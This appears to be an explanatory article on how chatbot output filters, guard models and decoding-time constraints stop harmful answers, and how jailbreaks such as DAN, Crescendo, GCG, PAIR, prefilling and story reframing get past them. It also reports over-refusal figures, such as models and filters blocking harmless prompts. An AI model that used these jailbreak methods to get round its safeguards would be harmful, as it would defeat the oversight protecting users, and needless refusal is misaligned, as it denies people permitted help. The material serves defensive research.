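# Output filters and generation-time constraints in chatbot safety, and whether either resists reframed requests

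## Where can a chatbot's answer be stopped?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text how writing tends to continue, and answer a question by continuing it. A model also learns things its developer does not want it to pass on, such as how to purify a restricted chemical or write ransomware. Developers have two broad ways of keeping such answers from users. An *output filter* is a separate check that reads the generated text and passes, blocks or replaces it. A *generation-time constraint* is anything that changes which words the model produces as it writes, whether through its training or through the procedure that picks each word.

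Users get past both output filters and generation-time constraints. Often they need no technical skill and just reframe the refused request as lines for a character in a story, as a hypothetical, or as a series of small questions that each look innocent. The remaining questions are how the two methods differ and whether anyone can show, by tests or by proof, that either resists a reframed request.

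### How a model writes

A language model generates its reply one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model takes the user's prompt and its own answer so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A procedure called *decoding* then picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities.

Suppose the text so far is "The locksmith reached for her", and the model gives "keys" a probability of 0.50, "tools" 0.30, "phone" 0.15 and all other tokens together 0.05. (The numbers are invented.) The decoder draws a random number between 0 and 1. Anything below 0.50 yields "keys", anything from 0.50 to 0.80 yields "tools", and so on up the scale. If the draw is 0.62, the sentence now ends in "tools", and the model runs again on the longer text. Its new probabilities depend on that choice: a sentence about tools continues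 differently from a sentence about a phone. The loop stops when the draw lands on a token that marks the end of the answer. The probability of a complete answer x₁, x₂, …, x_T to a prompt P is therefore a product of the single steps:

p(x₁, …, x_T | P) = p(x₁ | P) × p(x₂ | P, x₁) × … × p(x_T | P, x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

A model produces a refusal the same way it produces any other reply, by sampling tokens. The tokens that open a refusal have a high probability after some prompts and a low one after others, and no separate switch inside the model turns answers off. If a prompt draws a refusal 98 times in 100, a user who sends it fifty times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one reply that isn't a refusal (1 − 0.98⁵⁰, if the draws are independent). Kumari's November 2026 *Business Standard* article, *Explained*, reports a warning from Microsoft that a prompt that fails once may get a different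 result when the user repeats or alters it.

### From the prompt to the account

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a short story in which a retired locksmith teaches an apprentice to open a front door without the key. The company that runs the chatbot does not allow lessons in burglary. A novelist might send this request, and someone planning to break into a neighbour's house might send it in exactly the same words.

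The first check is the *input filter*, which is separate from the model and reads the prompt before the model answers. It typically scores the prompt for harmfulness and blocks it above some threshold. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a study of one such filter, used a more graded arrangement. The filter blocked prompts that scored above an upper threshold. It let prompts in an intermediate range through to the model, but then checked the answer as well. The locksmith story could easily fall in that intermediate range, since the filter at first has only the prompt to go on.

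The model's own training is the next place an answer can be stopped. Developers train a model on feedback from people or other AI systems, so that it is likely to refuse harmful requests and unlikely to refuse ordinary ones. With the locksmith story, training might make the model decline, or write the scene but stay vague about the lock. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes training as the first line of defence against misuse, though not yet robust enough to prevent all of it. Developers also train models to refuse disguised requests. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), which introduced a model family released that summer, states that the model learned to refuse prohibited cybersecurity help even when users hide their intent.

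An operator can also intervene during decoding, changing how the next token is picked without changing the model. In the invented example, a decoder could set the probability of "tools" to zero and rescale the rest, raising "keys" from 0.50 to about 0.71 and "phone" from 0.15 to about 0.21. Banning one word is far too crude for real use, because it would also block the word in harmless sentences, but practical methods intervene at the same point. Trained behaviour and altered decoding are the two forms of generation-time constraint, and both act on the probabilities from which the answer is generated.

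The model computes those probabilities from long lists of intermediate numbers, called its *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the activations instead of the text. It needs little extra computation because the model has already done nearly all of the work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in which a probe screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a check that needs more computation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that similar classifiers on the two larger GPT-5.6 models can stop an unsafe answer partway through.

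The output filter works on the text itself. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write the arrangement with a filter at each end as

Filter(LLM(Filter(P)))

where the inner filter screens the prompt P and the outer one screens whatever the model returns. The outer filter has an advantage with the locksmith story. By now the scene exists, and it either contains usable instructions or only some atmosphere and a click.

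An output filter can stop an answer before it is finished. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a *streaming classifier*, which scores the unfinished answer at every token and cuts it off once the score passes a threshold. The cutoff has to be prompt. During testing, a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and one participant's report looked like a complete bypass until the team found the bug. Cunningham and colleagues later used an *exchange classifier*, which judges the answer together with the prompt that produced it. In higher-risk cases, OpenAI's system for GPT-5.6 can also pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, and it withholds the text if the answer fails the review.

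Streaming classifiers and probes are filters, though they are easy to confuse with generation-time constraints because they run while the model is still writing. They can stop an answer, but they don't change the probabilities of the next token.

The last place to intervene is the account. Monitoring across conversations can detect patterns that no single exchange contains. A user who requests the locksmith story on Monday, then asks about alarm sensors on Tuesday and police response times on Wednesday, seems less likely to be a novelist. For GPT-5.6, flagged activity can trigger a review of the user's other conversations. OpenAI lists offline detection and disruption of threats, alongside trained refusals and classifiers, as a layer for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. This kind of check usually comes too late to stop the answer that prompted it, but it can prevent later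 ones.

### Jailbreaks and reframing

A *jailbreak* is a prompt or conversation that gets a model to give an answer its safeguards should prevent. *Reframing* is a jailbreak in ordinary language that keeps the goal of a request but changes its setting, speaker, style or order. The locksmith story is an attempt at reframing if the user wants the instructions; otherwise it is a request for fiction.

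Two well-known ways to reframe a request are "Do Anything Now" (DAN), which asks ChatGPT to play a character without rules, and Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers described in 2024. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and gradually moves towards the restricted subject, building on the model's own replies. Kumari cites Microsoft's finding that Crescendo could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges.

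GCG, which Xin and colleagues class as an optimisation-based method, appends a string of tokens to the request and repeatedly adjusts it. It uses gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would shift the model's output, and keeps the changes that make compliance more likely. The result is mostly a jumble of word fragments and punctuation. Ordinary users don't type such strings, so their oddness is a clue for a filter. A reframed request lacks this clue because it resembles the many innocent requests for stories, role-play and advice that a chatbot receives every day.

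A prompt counts as reframing because of how it reads, regardless of who or what wrote it. PAIR, another method in Xin and colleagues' survey, has one language model write and revise prompts aimed at a second one. Those prompts are in plain language, so they count as reframing. Attackers also mix techniques. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test of commercial chatbots by the research organisation FAR.AI, assembled 67 building blocks from the published literature, code repositories and online forums. Some are role-plays and narratives, others are encodings that disguise the text, and there are more than 100 million valid combinations. When such a mixture succeeds, the result alone does not show how much the story contributed and how much the encoding did.

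### Success rates and false positives

Researchers usually report the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that yield an answer judged harmful by a human or, more often, another language model. Xin and colleagues argue that an attempt should count only if the prompt passes the input filter, the answer passes the output filter and the judge finds the answer harmful. Earlier studies mostly attacked the model without filters. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 also tests jailbreaks without the production safeguards, to measure the model layer alone, so its success rates do not show how often jailbreaks would work on the finished product.

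The success rate depends just as much on the attacks in the sample. Sharma and colleagues give two figures for versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with safety training but no classifiers. The success rate was about 14% on prompts from *red teamers*, people who attack a system to test it, and 86% on a set of automatically assembled jailbreaks. The red teamers had been working against a system with classifiers and had often changed the meaning of the question to get past them, which probably explains why so few of their prompts produced harmful answers. The automatic set excluded every prompt that had failed against a model with no safety training. The judges also applied different thresholds.

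A chatbot that refuses every request has a perfect attack success rate of 0%, but it is useless. The attack success rate should therefore be reported with the rate of *false positives*, harmless prompts or answers that a safeguard blocks. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) acknowledges that its own safety score counts polite refusals as safe and so cannot detect excessive refusal. *aiXamine* (2025) gives the example "How to kill a Python process", a routine programming question with an alarming verb. *XSTest* (2023) collected safe prompts of this sort, and Llama 2, a model of that year, fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%. Xin and colleagues paired each of their 417 harmful prompts with a harmless one on the same topic. This is a harder test than everyday chat because the topic alone doesn't show which prompts are harmful.

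*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* sorts every prompt into one of four outcomes (input blocked, model refused, output blocked, answered). This showed that the external filter, rather than the model, caused most refusals of safe prompts. Such counts still need checking, because one of the three refusals recorded for the model without a filter was actually an answer. The keyword detector had misread the model's reply to a question about pineapples joining political parties.

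Sharma and colleagues' prototype withstood an estimated 3,000 hours or more of red teaming, but it also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, too much for anyone to deploy it. An improved method brought false positives down to about 1.74% with comparable rules. A version that covered only chemical weapons added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, and Cunningham and colleagues later reached a refusal rate of 0.05% with a newer system. However, the red teamers spent those hours on the prototype. The success rates for the improved classifiers come from automated tests and from old prompts that weren't written to attack them.

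Developers choose how strictly to block requests. Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls a "safety margin". It widened this margin for the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model. OpenAI reports that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than those of earlier models. It acknowledges that they also inconvenience benign users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

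### Universal jailbreaks

One harmful answer is often of little use, because someone carrying out a long technical process needs many correct answers in a row, and an attack that works on one question may fail on the next. Researchers are therefore interested in the *universal jailbreak*, one strategy that works on most prohibited requests in a domain. Sharma and colleagues show the difference with a simple model. Their best red teamer got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions. If each step of a ten-step process had that 60% chance, independently of the others, all ten would succeed about 0.6% of the time. Sharma and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not an estimate, because real steps are not independent and partial answers also help.

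Studies differ on how much counts as "most." Sharma and colleagues require highly detailed answers to the vast majority of queries in a domain, which Cunningham and colleagues paraphrase as a majority. Timm and colleagues require a success rate above 75% in at least one of five domains. OpenAI refers more loosely to attacks that work across many prompts or contexts.

These differences can reverse a study's conclusion. In Sharma and colleagues' program, nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers. If a universal jailbreak only had to produce answers at that level for a majority of the questions, all nine would count. No report contained answers to all ten at that level, and none contained fully detailed answers to more than five, so the published result is that nobody found a universal jailbreak. The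 stricter standard has some justification, since many of the high-scoring answers were long and padded, or responded to a question so softened that it was no longer very harmful.

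## How does an output filter decide what to block?

The simplest output filter is a *blocklist*, a list of words and patterns that an answer may not contain. A program checks each answer against the list and blocks it if anything matches. *SoK*, a survey of safeguards against jailbreaks (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), calls such filters rule-based, to distinguish them from filters that use a trained classifier or another language model.

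A blocklist can determine with certainty whether a text contains a given string of characters. This is useful when the string itself is the problem, as with a password or a customer's card number. Language models are less dependable at this. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on two of its safety models describes a test in which the operator told a model not to output a certain phrase and the user tried to trick it into doing so. OpenAI's general-purpose model gpt-oss-120b passed about 91% of the time. A program that searched each answer for the phrase would have caught every exact occurrence, but not a version with spaces between the letters.

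Most harmful answers have no fixed wording. A blocklist meant to stop burglary lessons might contain "lock pick", but the locksmith in the story could call the tool "my little piece of steel" throughout, and the filter would miss it. The same filter would block a museum's description of its antique lock picks. Adding "piece of steel" to the list would catch this version of the story, but it would also block much harmless writing about bridges and kitchen knives. Wang and colleagues list word substitution as a simple way to disguise a harmful prompt, and a user can just as easily ask for the substitution in the answer.

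### Classifiers that learn from examples

The developer of a trained classifier first writes a taxonomy of harms, and people then label thousands of texts according to it. The classifier learns from these examples to estimate how likely a new text is to fall into each category, so it doesn't need a list of words.

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) describes OpenAI's early moderation system. Its classifier scores text in five broad categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and three severe subcategories, such as hateful text that contains threats. It can recognise a threat in words that no blocklist contains, but it can also learn false associations from its training examples. An earlier version classified the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence, presumably because the phrase had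 appeared so often in hateful examples. Markov and colleagues added 69,000 artificial sentences that applied the same insults to groups of people and to objects, such as a blanket. The score for hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551 on a summary measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

Context also makes classification difficult. Under this taxonomy, "I will kill you" counts as violence, but Markov and colleagues acknowledge that the same sentence may be acceptable in fiction.

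In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) turned a language model into a filter, which Meta released publicly. Llama Guard receives a list of six harm categories with descriptions, a conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the chatbot's reply. It then writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories. Since "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens, the probability of that first token can serve as a score. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe but the reply is not, so the two need separate verdicts. Llama Guard also reads the question when it judges a reply, so it works as an exchange classifier.

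Filters of this type are now usually called guard models, and their developers train them on far more data than the 13,997 labelled prompts and responses that Inan and colleagues had. YuFeng-XGuard, a 2026 model that *TRACE* (2026) includes in a comparison of guard models, was trained on 2.8 million samples and also explains its verdicts. Some guard models also recognise refusals. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes this as one of three tasks of WildGuard, a guard model from 2024. Recognising refusals helps because a refusal often repeats the harmful topic, so a crude filter might flag it.

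On clear cases, the best guard models now do as well as much larger general-purpose models. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 filters from 17 developers. In its test of output filters, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba's Qwen Team, caught 95.8% of harmful answers and took 0.13 seconds per check. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model prompted to act as a judge, caught 95.4%, took 1.12 seconds and cost about eleven times as much. But the test left out borderline cases, and a language model wrote all the answers in it. Ambiguous answers such as the locksmith story are much harder to judge, and the test provides little evidence of how well filters handle them.

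### Classifiers that read a policy

A conventional classifier learns from examples that people labelled according to a set of rules, but it isn't given the rules themselves. If the operator changes a rule, someone must therefore label new examples and retrain the classifier. Llama Guard reduces this need by taking its categories as part of the input. To train it to flag only the categories listed there, Inan and colleagues sometimes removed the violated category from an example's instructions and changed the example's label to "safe".

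OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that take the operator's written policy along with the text and reason through the policy before giving a verdict. The operator changes the rules by editing the policy. A trade school for locksmiths could permit detailed descriptions of locks and a homework service for children could forbid them, with both using the same model.

This flexibility makes the models slower and sometimes less accurate. OpenAI tested them with several policies at once and counted a verdict as correct only if it was right under every policy. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%, slightly ahead of GPT-5's reasoning version at 43.2%. This measure understates accuracy on individual policies, since a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five independent policies would score only 47%. Still, OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier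 trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. It also warns that the model's written reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy, so an operator can't assume the reasoning describes the rules accurately.

### Scores, thresholds and rare events

Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the filter blocks an answer. Suppose the locksmith story scores 60 out of 100. The filter blocks it if the threshold is 50 but allows it if the threshold is 70. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful answers but also more harmless ones. As long as some harmless answers score higher than some harmful ones, any threshold will block some harmless answers or let some harmful ones through.

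The right threshold also depends on whose rules apply. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) introduces a third label, "controversial", for content that some operators would allow and others would not. To find such content, the team trained pairs of models on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, so that one model flagged more text than the other. The team then applied the new label to text on which the two disagreed. An operator can run Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, or in loose mode, which allows it.

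The choice of mode makes a large difference. The Qwen Team reports F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful texts that a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On prompts from a dataset called Aegis, the largest Qwen3Guard model scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The order reversed because the people who labelled the two datasets had different ideas of what counts as harmful. Labellers disagreed less about answers than about prompts, because a written answer leaves less to guess. The Qwen Team suggests that some labellers let borderline prompts pass on the assumption that the chatbot will answer them safely, whereas others block them.

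*FlexGuard* (2026) proposes a finer scale, a risk score from 0 to 100 with a separate threshold for each deployment. It also reports that existing filters get markedly worse when the required strictness changes, even with retuned thresholds. Retuning moves the cutoff but leaves the ranking of texts unchanged, so it can't correct a filter that ranks texts in the wrong order for the new policy.

Even an accurate filter will produce mostly false alarms if harmful exchanges are rare. Consider one million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful ones raises 90 correct flags and misses 10. If it also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless exchanges, that adds about 1,000 false positives. Only 90 of roughly 1,090 flags are correct, or about 8%. In general, if *h* is the share of exchanges that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the filter catches and *f* the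 false-positive rate, then

share of flags that are correct = (h × c) / (h × c + (1 − h) × f)

The invented figures are close to real ones. Among prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled from OpenAI's traffic, 0.04% (400 per million) involved self-harm and 0.017% (170 per million) involved hateful content with threats. The table shows variations on the example.

| Harmful exchanges per million | Harmful ones caught | Harmless ones flagged | Correct flags | False positives | Share of flags that are correct |
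|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 400 | 90% | 0.1% | 360 | about 1,000 | 26% |
| 100 | 95% | 1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| 100 | 70% | 0.01% | 70 | about 100 | 41% |

The lower threshold in the third row catches five more harmful exchanges than the threshold in the first row, but also produces about 9,000 more false positives. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the harm. An operator might accept it to block help with biological weapons but not to block rude jokes.

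Published tests are often too small to measure low false-positive rates precisely. Waibl and colleagues measured a rate of 0.0% when Qwen3Guard checked answers, but they tested it on only 300 harmless ones. A filter with a true rate of 1% would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300, and it would raise about 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless exchanges. The test is large enough to identify a bad filter, such as a small general-purpose model that flagged 6.9% of the harmless answers, but not to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.01%.

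### Finished and unfinished answers

A filter that reads the finished answer has the most information, but the user has to wait while the answer is written. At 50 tokens per second, a 600-token answer takes 12 seconds. Chatbots usually avoid this delay by showing the text as it is generated. If the filter still checks only at the end, the user may already have read or copied a harmful answer before it is flagged and deleted from the screen.

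An operator could rerun an ordinary guard model on the answer as it grows. The Qwen Team tried this for comparison, resubmitting everything written so far after every 32 tokens. For a 320-token answer, the guard model processes 1,760 tokens over ten checks. For a 3,200-token answer, it processes 161,600, because each check includes all the text from earlier checks.

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard reads each token only once. It is a language model separate from the chatbot, with small classifiers attached to its last layer. After each token, the classifiers convert the guard model's own activations into probabilities for "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe".

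To train such a guard, the team needed to know at which token an answer becomes harmful, and people seldom agree on that. It therefore produced the labels automatically:

1. The procedure cuts a harmful answer off after a given token, and several language models continue it in different ways.
2. The ordinary version of Qwen3Guard judges the completed answers. If at least 85% of them are unsafe or controversial, the token becomes a candidate.
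3. A larger model then judges the cut-off text alone, without guessing how it might continue.
4. The first token that meets both conditions marks the boundary, and every token from there on receives the harmful label.

The check on the cut-off text prevents the guard from flagging an answer too soon. "Here is how to open the door:" might lead to instructions in most continuations, but it contains no useful information yet.

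A streaming guard also has more chances to make a mistake. In its comparison of such guards, *NExT-Guard* (2026) counts an answer as unsafe if the guard triggers at any point. Suppose a guard wrongly triggers on one harmless token in 100,000, independently each time. Over a 500-token answer, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.5%, five times the rate in the base-rate example. Qwen3Guard reduces this risk by requiring two suspicious tokens in a row.

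According to the Qwen Team, the streaming version scores about two points lower on average than the version that reads the whole answer. In a test of 813 answers, people marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence, and the guard's first flag fell within that sentence about 86% of the time. It did worse when the text included the chatbot's preliminary reasoning, which tends to be long and informal, detecting unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of those cases. The team also expects more errors on phrases that are ambiguous early in an answer. The opening of the locksmith story might look like the start of a lesson, although the rest of the scene describes no technique.

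Showing the text after a short delay partly solves this problem. If the operator holds back the latest 40 tokens, the user waits less than a second at the speed assumed above, and a guard that detects harmful text a sentence late can often still block it before it appears.

### What happens after a flag

The system usually replaces a flagged answer with a refusal, such as the stock apology that Wang and colleagues describe. This is easy to implement, but it discards any harmless parts of the answer. Alternatively, the system can rewrite the offending passage. A simple rule can black out a card number, but making the locksmith scene vague about the lock would take another language model, and the new version would need its own check.

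A flag can also trigger a stronger check. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content about subjects such as biology and self-harm, then has a slower model, Safety Reasoner, review it against a detailed taxonomy. In the base-rate example, suppose a second classifier examines the 1,090 flagged exchanges, confirms 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the others. That leaves 81 correct flags and about 10 false ones, so nearly 90% are now correct, but the system misses 19 harmful exchanges instead of 10. A real second classifier would probably do less well, because the harmless exchanges that reach it are the ones that most resemble harmful ones.

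Stronger checks also require more computation. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computation. To avoid keeping users waiting, the company sometimes runs Safety Reasoner alongside the conversation and intervenes if it finds something unsafe, but the user may have already seen the text.

The less reliable a flag is, the milder the response to it should be. With the first filter alone, refusing every flagged answer would inconvenience about 1,000 innocent users, most of whom could rephrase and try again. Suspending every flagged account would be much harder to justify.

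Finally, the system can discard the flagged passage and let the chatbot try again. The Qwen Team tested this on a small Qwen model with a method called CARE, which holds back 40 tokens, goes back when the streaming guard flags a passage, and allows up to five new attempts. A large language model acting as judge rated 47.5% of the chatbot's answers to a set of harmful prompts as safe without CARE and 85.7% with it. With WildGuard as the judge, the figures were 64.7% and 95.7%, so the improvement is clear even though the two judges' scores differ. CARE added an average wait of about 70 tokens. Ratings for answer quality also rose, from 50.0 to 66.4.

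After going back, the model could produce the same passage again from the same probabilities, so CARE adds a step called introspection, which steers the next attempt towards a safer answer. With this step, the system both filters the text and influences how the model writes it.

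## How can an answer be constrained while it is being generated?

CARE influences the model's writing only after a filter has flagged a passage. Other methods constrain every answer from the start. Some change the token probabilities after the model has computed them, some monitor the model's activations and intervene when these look suspicious, and others train the model to write differently.

### Banning tokens

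A language model first computes a raw score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The simplest constraint, a *hard mask*, bans a token, as in the earlier example with "tools". It sets the token's logit to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero, so the model can't produce that token however the user words the request.

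This guarantee applies to tokens, not meanings. "Lockpick" might be one token in one model and three in another, and banning each piece would also ban many harmless words. A decoder could instead ban only the token that completes the forbidden word, but the locksmith in the story could still use other words, just as with a blocklist. When a blocklist does find a match, it withholds the whole answer, whereas a mask only makes the model pick another word and continue the lesson.

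Masks are more useful for enforcing a format, such as valid computer code or a choice between "yes" and "no". Format constraints can weaken safety, for example by excluding the tokens that would begin a refusal.

### Shifting the probabilities

A less strict method makes some tokens more likely and others less so. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, attacked Vicuna, an early open chatbot, with the GCG jailbreak and studied the first token of its answer. "Sure" was by far the most likely, but "I", "Sorry" and "As", which often begin a refusal, still ranked near the top. SafeDecoding raises their probabilities until one of them is likely to be chosen.

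To do this, it needs a second version of the model that refuses more readily. Xu and colleagues collected 36 harmful questions, had the model answer them, kept only the refusals and fine-tuned a copy of the model on these. During decoding, the original and the copy each compute probabilities for the next token. SafeDecoding keeps the tokens that rank highly in both lists, extending the lists until they have at least five tokens in common. All other tokens get a probability of zero, so this step is in effect a hard mask. Each remaining token x then receives the value

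P(x) = p_base(x) + α × (p_safe(x) − p_base(x))

where p_base is the original model's probability and p_safe is the copy's. With α = 0 the result is the original model, and with α = 1 it is the copy. Xu and colleagues used α = 3, which goes well past the copy and exaggerates the difference between the two.

The table works through one step with invented probabilities. Some of the resulting values are negative, so they need converting to probabilities. The last column uses softmax, which *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) mentions as one way to do this.

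| Next token | Original model | Safety-tuned copy | Value with α = 3 | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.80 | 0.10 | −1.30 | 0.03 |
| "I" | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 0.54 |
| "Here" | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| "Sorry" | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| "As" | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The probability of "Sure" falls from 80% to 3%, and the answer now probably starts with "I", as in "I cannot". For a harmless question, the two models usually assign similar probabilities, so the term in brackets is close to zero and the most likely token stays the same. SafeDecoding makes this adjustment for only the first two tokens, and the original model then continues alone. This saves computation and interferes less with ordinary answers.

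In the original tests on Vicuna, SafeDecoding cut the success rate of DeepInception, which hides a request in nested stories, from 100% to 0%. The success rate of PAIR, which also uses plain language, fell from 88% to 4%. However, Xu and colleagues counted an answer as safe if it contained a stock refusal phrase, and in 31 of 250 responses the model first refused and then complied. Their other measure, a harm rating by GPT-4 from 1 to 5, can catch such answers, and it also improved, from 3.62 to 1.08 for DeepInception.

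Later tests were less favourable. In *Root Defence Strategies* (Zeng, Shang and colleagues, 2024), Vicuna with SafeDecoding refused 64% of the harmless questions taken from XSTest, compared with 4% without it. A copy trained only on refusals probably learns to refuse anything that sounds alarming, and a large α strengthens this tendency.

### Why the first few tokens matter

SafeDecoding can work with only two tokens because a model's ordinary safety training also acts mostly on the start of an answer. In this training, developers give the model examples of good refusals, or have it write several answers and reward the better ones. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this mainly changes the first few tokens. They call this *shallow safety alignment*.

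In one experiment, researchers gave 330 harmful instructions to a version of Llama 2 with no safety training, and it gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. When the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue, the figure fell to 2.1%. The model had learned from ordinary text that such an apology usually leads to a refusal. Safety training can therefore produce good test results merely by making such openings likely.

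To check whether it really works this way, Qi and colleagues took a set of harmful answers and compared the next-token probabilities of models with and without safety training at each position. The two differed much more over the first few tokens than later on. The effect is easy to see if a harmful answer is split into its first token, h₁, and the rest:

p(harmful answer) = p(h₁) × p(rest | h₁)

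If training lowers p(h₁) from 0.5 to 0.001 and doesn't change the other factor, the harmful answer becomes 500 times less likely. But once h₁ is in place, for whatever reason, the rest of the answer is as likely as it was before training.

In a *prefilling attack*, the attacker writes an agreeable opening for the model's answer, which some developers' interfaces allow, and the model continues from there. The safety-trained Llama 2 gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time with five prefilled tokens and 57.0% with 40. GCG instead searches for a string that makes an agreeable opening likely. A user of an ordinary chat window can't prefill an answer, but asking for a story may have a similar effect, since stories don't usually begin with "I cannot".

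Training methods help to explain the problem. People who write example answers don't start giving burglary instructions and then break off to refuse. When developers train the model on its own answers, it soon begins nearly every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, so it rarely produces a harmful continuation for the training to penalise.

More recent models have the same weakness. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that prefilling 25 tokens reduced refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. When Wang, Zhu and Cheng prefilled 20 tokens, the attack succeeded against Vicuna 68.8% of the time with or without SafeDecoding. SafeDecoding's safety-tuned copy of the model was trained only on refusals that begin at the first token, so it was probably no more likely than the original to start refusing partway through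 an answer.

### Constraining the rest of the answer

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on examples that people don't naturally write. Each of 256 harmful requests had a matching harmful answer and refusal. Half the time the refusal came at once, and half the time it came after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. The delayed refusals make the text jump incoherently from instructions to an apology, but they teach the model to recover from a bad start. With 40 prefilled tokens, the attack success rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The training also helped against GCG, an attack it hadn't covered, whose success rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests.

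The protection fades in longer answers. Zhang and colleagues tested a Gemma 2 model with this training on 500 prefilled tokens, far more than the 100 used in the training examples. It refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests. That is much better than the original model, which almost never refused, but an attacker could prefill more text. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method with a more lasting effect. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the method's average score for how strongly it suppresses harmful text was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for a standard method. The measurements stop at token 128, but many harmful answers are much longer.

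Retraining a large model is expensive, so Wang, Zhu and Cheng applied Qi and colleagues' deeper training to a small model, TinyLlama, and used it to guide larger models during decoding. Their method builds on *speculative sampling*, a common way to speed up decoding. A small model drafts several tokens, the large model checks them all at once, and the decoder discards everything from the first rejected token onwards.

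Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding also uses the share of drafted tokens that pass the check as a warning sign. On an ordinary maths problem, the two models mostly agree. If an attacker has prefilled a harmful opening, the small model drafts a refusal while the large one tends to continue the harmful text, so fewer tokens pass. While agreement is high, the decoder chooses mainly from tokens that both models rank highly. When agreement drops, it chooses from tokens that either model ranks highly and gives the small model more weight (α rises from 0.3 to 0.8 for Llama 2). The decoder can then produce a refusal even if the large model gives it a very low probability.

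With 20 prefilled tokens, the attack success rate fell from 34.2% to 5.8% on the smaller Llama 2 model and from 68.8% to 10.3% on Vicuna. However, a weak model, TinyLlama, influences every answer. The larger Llama 2 model's score on a set of maths problems fell from 32.3% to 26.5% because TinyLlama is very bad at maths.

Root Defence Strategies uses no second chatbot. At each step, it takes the model's most likely next tokens, estimates the activations that would follow each one, and rates the results with a small classifier. The decoder then picks a token by its rating, so the model's own probabilities only determine which tokens are considered. Zeng and colleagues trained the classifier on just 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions. It was poor at sorting individual tokens into safe and harmful, but after a harmful question it tended to score the tokens of a refusal differently from those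 of a compliant answer, and the decoder relies on this difference.

The resulting answers can look odd. When Zeng and colleagues asked for the best way to steal a car, the answer began as though it would explain, then continued that doing so "is not advisable". Across three sets of harmful questions, Vicuna's average compliance rate fell from 42.3% to 5.3%, and it refused none of the harmless questions. But none of these questions used a jailbreak, so the results provide little evidence about reframing. The classifier also can't steer towards a safe answer if no token on the shortlist leads towards one.

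### Disrupting harmful representations

All of these methods try to make the model choose different words. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) instead changed the activations that produce the words. They reasoned that countless prompts can lead to instructions for a weapon, but the model has to represent those instructions internally each time. If training disrupts that representation, the wording of the prompt should matter less.

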